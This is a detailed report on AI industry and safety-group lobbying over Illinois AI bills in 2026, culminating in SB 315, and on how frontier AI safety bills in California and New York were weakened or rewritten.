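# AI industry lobbying on Illinois AI bills in spring 2026

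## The Transformer report and how bills move in Springfield

In the spring of 2026 the Illinois General Assembly, the state legislature in Springfield, considered dozens of bills on artificial intelligence. Some would make AI developers easier to sue, while one would protect them from lawsuits. Others would require developers to publish safety plans, or would limit chatbots and the trade in personal data. AI companies, their trade associations and groups that campaign for AI safety lobbied over these bills. On July 6 Governor JB Pritzker signed one of them, SB 315, which covers the developers of the most powerful models.

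Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI politics, published an early account of the lobbying, *AI's next big blue battleground*, in late March. The article starts from a tip, received a few weeks earlier, that "accelerationist" lobbyists and industry representatives were in talks with the legislature's leaders and wanted to push the pending AI bills towards "light-touch" rules. The author thought this sounded like a repeat of California and New York, where lawmakers had drawn up strict bills and then weakened them in negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

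Transformer could not confirm the tip. Its reporting "did not reveal a coordinated effort among legislative leaders or at governor level", so the talks remain an allegation from an unnamed source. Private meetings leave few traces, so the talks may have happened without the reporter finding evidence of them, but that is no reason to treat the tip as partly confirmed.

Later coverage also leaves open whether industry had steered the leaders of the legislature towards weak rules in March. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, an article for the nonprofit Capitol News Illinois, described months of closed-door negotiation that involved Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had hired Springfield lobbyists. This is evidence of private lobbying, but not of that earlier influence, and the bill that came out of the negotiations included a yearly outside audit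 that went beyond what California and New York require.

Transformer's other findings were more ordinary. Meta had spent more than $560,000 on state races through a political committee. State Senator Rachel Ventura's office had sent her bills to Apple, Google and the trade association TechNet for comment, and she said she had received no meaningful response. No industry advocate had yet testified or commented publicly on her bills specifically or on the main House safety bill. Transformer also reported that SB 3444, a bill to shield developers from liability, resembled an idea floated by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, went further and called the bill an OpenAI initiative.

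SB 3444 is the closest match in the public record to what the tipster described, because its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, is part of the Senate's leadership. But he filed it under his own name in early February, and sponsoring a company's proposal is different from privately agreeing with other leaders to soften other members' bills.

The tip uses the word "accelerationist", which in arguments about AI means someone who wants the technology to advance as fast as possible and sees most regulation as an obstacle. Transformer did not apply the word to any lobbyist by name. The most likely candidates in its article are the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). They include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.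 The tip's other quoted term, "light-touch", describes rules that rely mainly on disclosure and voluntary standards, with few binding duties and low penalties. Whether a rule seems light depends on the alternative, so a duty to publish a safety plan looks light compared with a threat of class actions but rather heavy compared with no law at all.

"Industry representatives" is also imprecise, because the companies did not share one position. Anthropic supported the House bill that paired safety duties with child protection, while OpenAI backed the liability shield. By May both companies supported SB 315, but TechNet objected to that bill's audits.

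### Who decides

The Illinois General Assembly's *Constitution of the State of Illinois* provides for 59 senators and 118 representatives. Democrats held the Senate by 40 to 19 and the House by 78 to 40 in March 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Illinois legislative session*. A bill needs a majority of all elected members in each chamber, which is 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House. Democrats could pass anything they agreed on without Republican votes, and they had the three-fifths majorities (36 and 71) needed to override a veto. Anyone who wanted to change an AI bill had to persuade Democrats, and in practice a fairly small number of them.

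The central figure in the Senate was Cunningham, of Chicago. He is president pro tempore, a leadership post, and he chaired the subcommittee on AI and social media, so he was in charge of the hearings on his own bill and on the bills most opposed to it. Mary Edly-Allen, of Libertyville, sponsored the main Senate safety bills and later SB 315. Ventura, of Joliet, had a large package of bills, including two she called "heavy hitters," one on data privacy and one on lawsuits against developers.

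In the House, Daniel Didech of Buffalo Grove sponsored the safety bill HB 4705 and eventually carried SB 315 as well. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch set up a working group on AI early in the year so that House Democrats could agree on an approach. Its chair is Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz of Glenview. She had already passed two laws on digital fakes, according to the Illinois House Democrats' announcement of her appointment.

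The two chambers shared few session weeks, and Moore found that their discussions of AI had run largely independently. In mid-May, Cunningham said that the leaders of the two chambers had met that week to develop a plan (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). This is slight evidence against the idea that leaders coordinated on AI bills in March, though it doesn't rule out talks with leaders in one chamber.

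### From filing to signature

The clerks must read each bill by title on three different days in each chamber. The first reading introduces the bill. A committee must then approve it before the second reading, when members of the full chamber can make changes called floor amendments. The vote comes at the third reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *2026 Illinois Senate Calendar* gave members until February 6 to file bills, until March 13 to get Senate bills out of committee and until April 17 to pass them. House bills had until March 27 to get out of committee.

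Illinois Realtors' *March 27, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026) describes a bill that misses the committee deadline as "technically dead", but legislators can extend the deadline or keep working on a bill that has missed it. The Senate moved the deadline for SB 3444 four times, from March 13 to March 27, then to April 24, May 15 and May 22. HB 4705 missed its deadline in the House, but representatives took testimony on it in early May, and ten of them signed on as co-sponsors on May 8. A stalled bill could therefore still be worth lobbying over. Plenty of other bills were never likely to move. Transformer calls these "messaging bills" because they show voters where a lawmaker stands.

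In a subject matter hearing, members take testimony on a topic or a batch of bills without voting that day. Cunningham's subcommittee held two of these online, on April 9 and 10, and covered nearly 50 bills in almost 11 hours. The subcommittee's official list, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media* (2026), has 55 bills, on subjects ranging from companion chatbots to an aquifer. Sue Rezin, a Republican from Morris, has ten bills on the list, the most of any senator.

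The industry also made its main argument at the hearings. Schweikert's *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* quotes Jarrett Catlin of TechNet: "Our core concern is creating a patchwork environment." The argument is that differing state laws burden companies, so states should copy one another or leave the matter to Congress. A federal law could override the state laws altogether, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump had signed an executive order against broad state regulation in December 2025, but Congress had passed no preemption law.

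The shell bill turned out to be the most important device. Lawmakers file a shell bill with trivial content, such as a one-word change, so that an amendment can later replace the whole text. The label "TECH" in the title identifies a shell bill and has nothing to do with technology. The Caucus Blog (2025), which gives the House Republicans' view, counted more than 1,300 shell bills in the 2025 session. Because a committee has already approved the shell, new text can skip the filing deadline and reach the floor quickly. An amendment may need only one hour's public notice, compared with six days for a new bill. House Republicans regard this as a way to sneak controversial measures through. In a Center Square report carried by WJPF, Representative Maurice West, a Democrat, defended shell bills as useful for last-minute fixes.

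SB 315 began as a shell bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Senate President Don Harmon filed it in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", to amend a law on predatory loans. It passed a committee that March, then sat for more than a year. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the loan text with an AI safety act, and the Senate passed the result ten days later. The other bills in the Senate's AI package probably came about the same way, because they also have low numbers, such as 316 and 340, while most of the AI bills from February 2026 are in the 3000s.

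This means that the witness slips on any one bill give only a partial picture of who wanted what. A witness slip is the public form on which a person or organization records support for or opposition to a bill. The ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois Witness Slip FAQ* explains that each posted hearing needs a new slip, and that a position on an amendment is separate from a position on the bill. Slips also stay with the bill number, so a company that had opposed one of Edly-Allen's February bills would have had to file again, at short notice, when she moved to SB 315.

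The session was due to end on May 31. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after that date can't take effect before June 1 of the following year unless three-fifths of each chamber vote for an earlier date. The legislature has 30 days after passage to present a bill to the governor, who then has 60 days to sign it, veto it or send it back with specific changes. If he does none of these, the bill becomes law.

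### Laws already in force

Illinois already had several laws that apply to AI. Since 2019, a state law has required employers to tell job applicants when they use AI in video interviews. A 2024 amendment to the state's human rights law bans AI-based discrimination at work. It took effect on January 1, 2026, but in April the Illinois Chamber of Commerce complained that the state still had not adopted rules to implement it. Gong-Gershowitz's two laws protect people against unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness and let them sue over sexual deepfakes. Another law covers AI in mental health treatment, and the older Biometric Information Privacy Act can apply to some AI products, such as meeting tools. These laws all deal with particular uses of AI, and none sets safety duties for the companies that build the most powerful models. Much of the 2026 lobbying was about such duties.

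### The main bills and their terms

| Bill | Sponsor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Cunningham | Shield frontier developers from liability if they meet set conditions |
| SB 3502 | Ventura | Open AI developers to product liability suits |
| HB 5044 | Gong-Gershowitz | Define chatbots as products and give providers a duty to prevent injury |
| SB 3261 and HB 4705 | Edly-Allen; Didech | Require public safety and child protection plans, with audits |
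| SB 3312 | Edly-Allen | Require safety frameworks and incident reports |
| SB 315 | Edly-Allen; Didech in the House | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits |
| SB 3890 | Ventura | Give consumers more control over their data |
| SB 3368 | Rezin | Make companies liable for harmful chatbot answers |
| SB 316 | Laura Ellman | Require suicide and self-harm protocols for companion chatbots |
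| SB 317 | Ventura | Require customer service chatbots to disclose that they are automated |
| SB 340 | Laura Murphy | Let consumers opt out of data sales and targeted ads |

A frontier model is one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. SB 315 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, while SB 3444 sets it at more than $100 million in computing costs. SB 315's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe from its models. It must also undergo a third-party audit, in which an independent body checks whether it complies with its safety duties.

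SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident, of a listed kind, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. SB 3444's liability shield covers "critical harms", which are certain disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion or more in damage to property. A liability shield, or safe harbor, protects a company from being held legally responsible for harm if it meets set conditions.

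### Timeline for 2026

- **January 29 to February 5:** Didech files HB 4705, followed by Edly-Allen with SB 3261 and SB 3312, Cunningham with SB 3444 and Ventura with SB 3502.
- **February 18:** The four Senate bills go to Cunningham's subcommittee.
- **March 17:** Illinois holds its primary elections.
- **Late March:** Transformer publishes its article.
- **April 9 and 10:** The subcommittee hears testimony on nearly 50 bills.
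- **Early May:** House members hear experts on four AI bills, HB 4705 among them.
- **May 13:** Senate Democrats present a package of eight bills, with SB 315 at its center, and the Senate Executive Committee approves them the same day.
- **May 21:** The Senate passes SB 315.
- **May 27:** The House passes it.
- **June 26:** The legislature sends SB 315 to the governor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
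- **July 6:** Pritzker signs it in Chicago, with representatives of Anthropic present, as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported.

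## What happened to strict AI bills in California and New York

Transformer compares Illinois with California and New York, where it says strict AI bills became weaker, in large part because of industry influence. The bill texts are enough to check whether the bills became weaker. The reason is harder to establish because lawmakers seldom write down why they cut a clause, although a committee's staff in California did.

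### SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047 through the California legislature in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and adopt safeguards that outside auditors would check. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes these duties in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's successor. An early version of SB 1047 would also have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to review developers' yearly certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

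Companies asked for changes to the bill. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. Wiener announced a long list of amendments on August 15. Calvin explained each one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. They let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) had no duties under the bill.

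The bill's own side acknowledged the industry's influence. Wiener said that "we've addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Calvin linked the removal of the new division to worries about excessive overhead, and the narrower penalties to worries about premature enforcement. But he credited academics and open-source developers as well as companies, and some amendments made the bill tougher. Developers would have to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and auditors who knowingly misled the state could face penalties. The amended bill kept the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

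The Assembly passed the bill by 49 to 15, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 29 to 9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the announcement of the Senate vote from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted him calling the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure", though tech lobbyists would probably have disagreed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models and not smaller, specialized ones, which could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Taken at face value, his objections were that the bill regulated the wrong systems, not that it was too strict.

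Newsom was certainly under pressure to veto SB 1047. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The startup investor Y Combinator, the trade group Chamber of Progress and a16z also fought the bill. Near the top of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that he "buckled under industry pressure". That may well be right, but it is an inference from the lobbying and the veto that followed.

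In its Illinois article, Transformer wrote that the strict rules in California were "rivaled by a more light-touch bill", but did not name the bill. SB 53 is the most likely candidate, but Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the strict bill, and he introduced SB 53 months after the strict bill was vetoed, so the two never competed. Transformer may have meant another bill, but it is unclear which.

### SB 53, which lost its audits and became law

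After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to recommend a policy. Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the group had finished. Its final report came out in June, and Wiener's office then revised the bill to follow it more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The revised bill required developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents, but did not make them liable for harm. Wiener ended one of his posts about the amendments with "No liability", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted.

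The bill then grew stricter for a few weeks. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly outside audits to check whether developers followed their own safety plans. Staff wrote that this carried out the working group's advice on third-party assessments. The audits would start in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours of an incident that posed an imminent threat. It exempted developers with revenue under $100 million to spare smaller startups.

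Most of the cuts came in amendments dated September 5, about a week before the final votes. The committee's staff listed them in a new edition of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The first change listed was the removal of the audits. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold rose to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries. The attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which companies the law covers.

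| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 before the September 2025 cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasoning | Allowed |
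| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | Civil penalties, mainly for harm or imminent risk | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

The staff's statement is the best evidence in either state that opposition weakened a bill, because it comes from an official record and covers specific changes. However, it doesn't link each cut to the group that wanted it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Transformer reported that opponents complained, mostly privately in Wiener's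 office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The trade-secret complaint is consistent with the new confidentiality rule for internal assessments, but no comparable evidence shows who asked for the audits to be removed.

On August 11, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 did not include this general exemption. It lets the state designate federal rules that meet set conditions, but it still imposed its own duties on OpenAI.

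The other explanation for SB 53's shape is that Wiener was following the working group. This explains well why the bill emphasizes disclosure and omits liability, which the group's report hardly discussed. It can't explain why the bill lost its audits, since the committee had added them to implement the group's advice. Not every change between July and September favored developers, since the threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

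The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and said it protected communities while letting the industry thrive. The industry had split by then. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill, and Meta called the law "a positive step", but TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were among its opponents, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

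### The RAISE Act before it reached the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety plan, put safeguards in place, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either weapons of mass destruction or AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

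That text does not require audits. An earlier draft, S 6953-A from the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to hire an outside party each year to check their compliance, then publish a redacted report. It also would have protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Both provisions were gone by the time the legislature voted.

Two law firms give a different account of the audits. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the later amendments dropped the audit requirement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's duties. Both firms were probably working from the earlier draft. The amendments identify the text they replace as S 6953-B, which contains no audit requirement, so New York's legislators removed the audits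 months before the governor proposed anything. Industry groups were lobbying against the bill at the time and may have asked for the change, but there is no record of who did, or of the sponsors' reasons.

### Hochul's rewrite

After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, NetChoice, a tech trade group, and the American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one. Other AI companies and startups had instead been suggesting that the act should look more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

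In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, almost word for word. Legislators at first refused, and people close to the talks expected a veto if she insisted, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). They reached a deal, and she signed the bill on December 19. The resulting amendments, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed and replaced the original article.

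| | Early draft (S 6953-A) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | The same | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Smaller models that learn from a frontier model's output | Included | Included if training cost over $5 million | No special rule |
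| Releasing dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million; $30 million | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $3 million |
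| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |

The switch from computing costs to revenue exempts companies that build powerful models before they earn much from them. That switch and the removal of the rule on "distilled" models (smaller models that developers train with the help of a larger one) may also exempt Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," a source told Transformer (Lapowsky, 2025). The deadline for incident reports stayed the same, but fewer incidents count. The June text covered the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, a theft generally counts only if it results in death or injury.

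The legislators won back some stricter provisions. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the final version gives developers 72 hours from when they have reasonable grounds to believe an incident occurred. She had also proposed capping fines at $1 million, with no higher amount for repeat violations. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they approach them, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

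The amended act adds a few duties that weren't in the June text. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement with the office that names their major owners, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". Its provisions on fines, coverage and the release of dangerous models are weaker than those in the bill he had passed in June, but the act could still be stronger than California's law.

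### How much of this was lobbying?

The case that industry pressure changed New York's bill rests mostly on the timing of Hochul's draft and its resemblance to what companies wanted. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the draft removed key provisions the tech industry opposed. The draft also used the text that companies had recommended. The American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in the state. In the week of Hochul's proposal, the super PAC Leading the Future launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said one of Lapowsky's sources, who had seen the governor's edits but was guessing about her motives.

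Some of the evidence points the other way. Bores had raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser, so the bill's supporters were raising money for her too. The American Prospect cited sources who suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to extract as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions. Her first proposal also went further than New York's main tech lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If Hochul had simply been following the group's wishes, she would have kept that wording, although other companies may have asked her for more.

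The official explanation was that New York needed to lead in the absence of federal rules, with an approach that could be a model for the nation. This doesn't explain why any particular clause had to be removed. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, argued more convincingly that if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, the two states would in effect create a national standard. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the closer match as a step towards clearer expectations for companies operating in both states.

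The changes in both states arguably made the laws more workable. A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares startups that have no compliance staff. A developer can write one safety framework and use most of it in both states. In 2025 there was also reasonable doubt about who would carry out the audits, which is why the California committee had put them off until 2030. That doubt was a good reason to delay the audits but a weaker reason to drop them.

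Critics replied that a matching law adds little because SB 53 already binds the large developers, so a copy mainly lets New York's attorney general punish them too. A more basic disagreement is whether the state should judge a safety plan at all. California's law requires a developer to explain its approach, publish it and follow it, but sets no particular standard for the plan's content, so a company could comply by faithfully following a weak plan. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act as passed because it required reasonable protections and would have given the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them. The amended act requires more detail than California's law but also leaves the standard to the developer.

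Transformer's comparison therefore describes well what happened to the texts. Its account of the causes is best supported for SB 53, where the committee's staff tied the cuts to the opposition, and for the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. It is plausible but unproven for Newsom's veto and Hochul's rewrite. There is too little evidence to say why New York's legislators dropped the audits before they voted.

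### Where the two laws stand in late 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act passed the second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. She signed them around the time that the newsletter Transformer published its article comparing Illinois with New York. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

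## Who lobbied in Illinois, what they asked for and what they spent

Several groups that had lobbied over the California and New York bills, including OpenAI, Anthropic and TechNet, were also active in Springfield in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists there, though Moore didn't report how much they paid. The clearest evidence of what each group wanted comes from its representatives' statements to legislators and reporters. Campaign finance filings show what some of them spent on elections, which is separate from the cost of lobbying.

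### The AI companies

Munis (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing liability bills in April. In May, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the company's wider plan, which he called "reverse federalism", in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Since Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would ask large states to pass matching laws that together work as a national standard. The plan was modeled on data privacy, where tech lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates mostly saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they kept people from suing. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, to give the public confidence in AI.

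Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety campaign group Encode agreed that the company had influenced both laws and said it had weakened them. Their agreement strengthens the case that lobbying changed those laws, but lobbyists and their opponents both have a reason to overstate lobbyists' influence. Governor Newsom's spokesperson denied that any single stakeholder engineered his decisions.

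Anthropic's main representative in Springfield was James Hartmann, who handles state and local government affairs for the company in the region. He supported HB 4705 at the House hearing in the spring, according to The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire*. He said that leading developers should disclose their safety frameworks and the findings of their safety assessments, and report incidents to the state. California already required Anthropic to do roughly the same, so these duties would have added little to its work. HB 4705 also included audits and child protection rules, which went beyond the measures Hartmann listed.

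What Google and Meta wanted from the AI bills is less clear. Neither Cutinello nor Schweikert, who both covered the April hearings, reported testimony from either company. Meta lists TechNet and the Illinois Chamber of Commerce among the groups it worked with in 2025, so they may have represented its views. But Meta says membership doesn't mean it endorses everything a group does.

### Trade groups and employers

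TechNet represents technology companies across the country. Its director for Illinois and the Midwest, Ninia Linero, told Transformer that it was committed to working with Senator Ventura "and Illinois Senate leadership" on the AI bills. Transformer had received a tip about private talks, which makes the mention of Senate leaders notable. But trade groups routinely make such statements, and Linero didn't say that any talks had taken place.

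The American Innovators Network represents startups, which it calls "Little Tech". Y Combinator and a16z launched it in 2025 with several AI companies, according to Axios (2025). Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, joined later. a16z is one of the largest investors in the industry, and its founders also fund the super PAC Leading the Future. When the network announced a new executive director, it praised his record of winning policy changes in state legislatures, which suggests that it expected to do much of its work in the states.

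Zach Kahn, who represented the network at the House hearing, opposed HB 5044, the bill on chatbot providers' liability. He argued that separate state standards could hurt startups and favor big companies. Representative Didech replied that every carmaker has to install seat belts, whatever its size. Kahn agreed that core safety rules matter but said that broad liability would hurt small firms most.

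The Illinois Chamber of Commerce mostly spoke for businesses that use AI. Its senior director of government relations, Andrew Cunningham, told Schweikert that existing state laws could already cover people who use AI irresponsibly, and that many small businesses relied on AI to compete on limited budgets. Human resources professionals also went to the Capitol just before the March primary to talk to lawmakers about AI in employment. A rule about hiring software probably matters more to employers like these than a safety framework for frontier models.

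### The groups that wanted stricter rules

The Secure AI Project supported HB 4705. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified at the Senate hearing on April 9 that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide following conversations with chatbots. He also said at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

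OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's Calvin in 2025 over his work on California's SB 53. Calvin expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws without adding audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed a bill that included them. The Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes the power of large technology companies, commented mainly on the industry's election spending.

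The Secure AI Project and Encode also commissioned a poll of Illinois voters in February. Among Democrats and independents, 85% wanted legislation on catastrophic risks from AI, and nine in ten opposed exempting AI companies from legal liability. Poll sponsors usually hope for a particular answer, and asking about "catastrophic risks" can push people towards agreement, but it would take very slanted wording to get nine in ten from an evenly split public. Transformer's published figures leave out Republicans, so they don't quite support Wisor's statement that about 90% of lawmakers' constituents wanted action.

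### The patchwork argument

Nearly every industry group in Springfield warned about a patchwork of state laws, but they drew different conclusions from it.

Some industry groups wanted states to hold off on regulating AI. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network urged the US Senate to back a temporary pause, though it also promised to help state lawmakers write model legislation. At the April hearings, industry representatives recommended that Illinois leave AI regulation to the federal government. Congress was stalled and the president opposed broad rules, so following this advice would have meant no new law for the time being.

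Others accepted a state law if it resembled those already in force. TechNet's Jarrett Catlin warned the Senate subcommittee that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that companies might stop operating in the state. Lehane's plan also depends on states copying each other. OpenAI and Anthropic would have preferred a single federal law but supported SB 315 in the meantime. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Moore that laws like it were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach".

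The patchwork argument doesn't favor any particular level of regulation, since there would also be no patchwork if every state copied a strict law. In practice, advising states to copy existing laws tends to favor whatever the first states passed, and California and New York had passed weakened bills. A lawmaker who fully accepted that advice would have had to leave audits out of SB 315, even though California had postponed them mainly because of a shortage of auditors, which has nothing to do with patchworks.

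Catlin said that smaller companies would struggle to keep up with differing state laws. That objection is weak against SB 315, which spares smaller developers its main duties, but stronger against SB 3261, which would have covered chatbot developers with as little as $25 million in yearly revenue. The burden also depends on how the laws differ. A company that always reports incidents within New York's 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. Differing definitions are more of a nuisance, because lawyers have to check the same event against each state's wording. Contradictory laws would be worse still, though the industry's reported testimony included no example of them.

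Illinois could add audits without losing most of the uniformity that companies said they wanted. Two days after Pritzker signed SB 315, the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". A fair objection is that if companies follow the strictest state, one legislature sets rules for the whole country, though people elsewhere never voted for it. But this objection also applies to California's law, and TechNet was in effect asking Illinois to copy laws of that kind.

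### Trump's order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made the argument against a patchwork of state AI laws federal policy. The order said AI companies should be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that excessive state regulation was getting in the way. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force under the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and urged Congress to adopt uniform rules.

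An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law by itself. To stop Illinois from enforcing an AI law, the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to pass a law that overrides it. Schweikert found that, as of mid-April, the Justice Department had made no move to sue states over their AI regulations.

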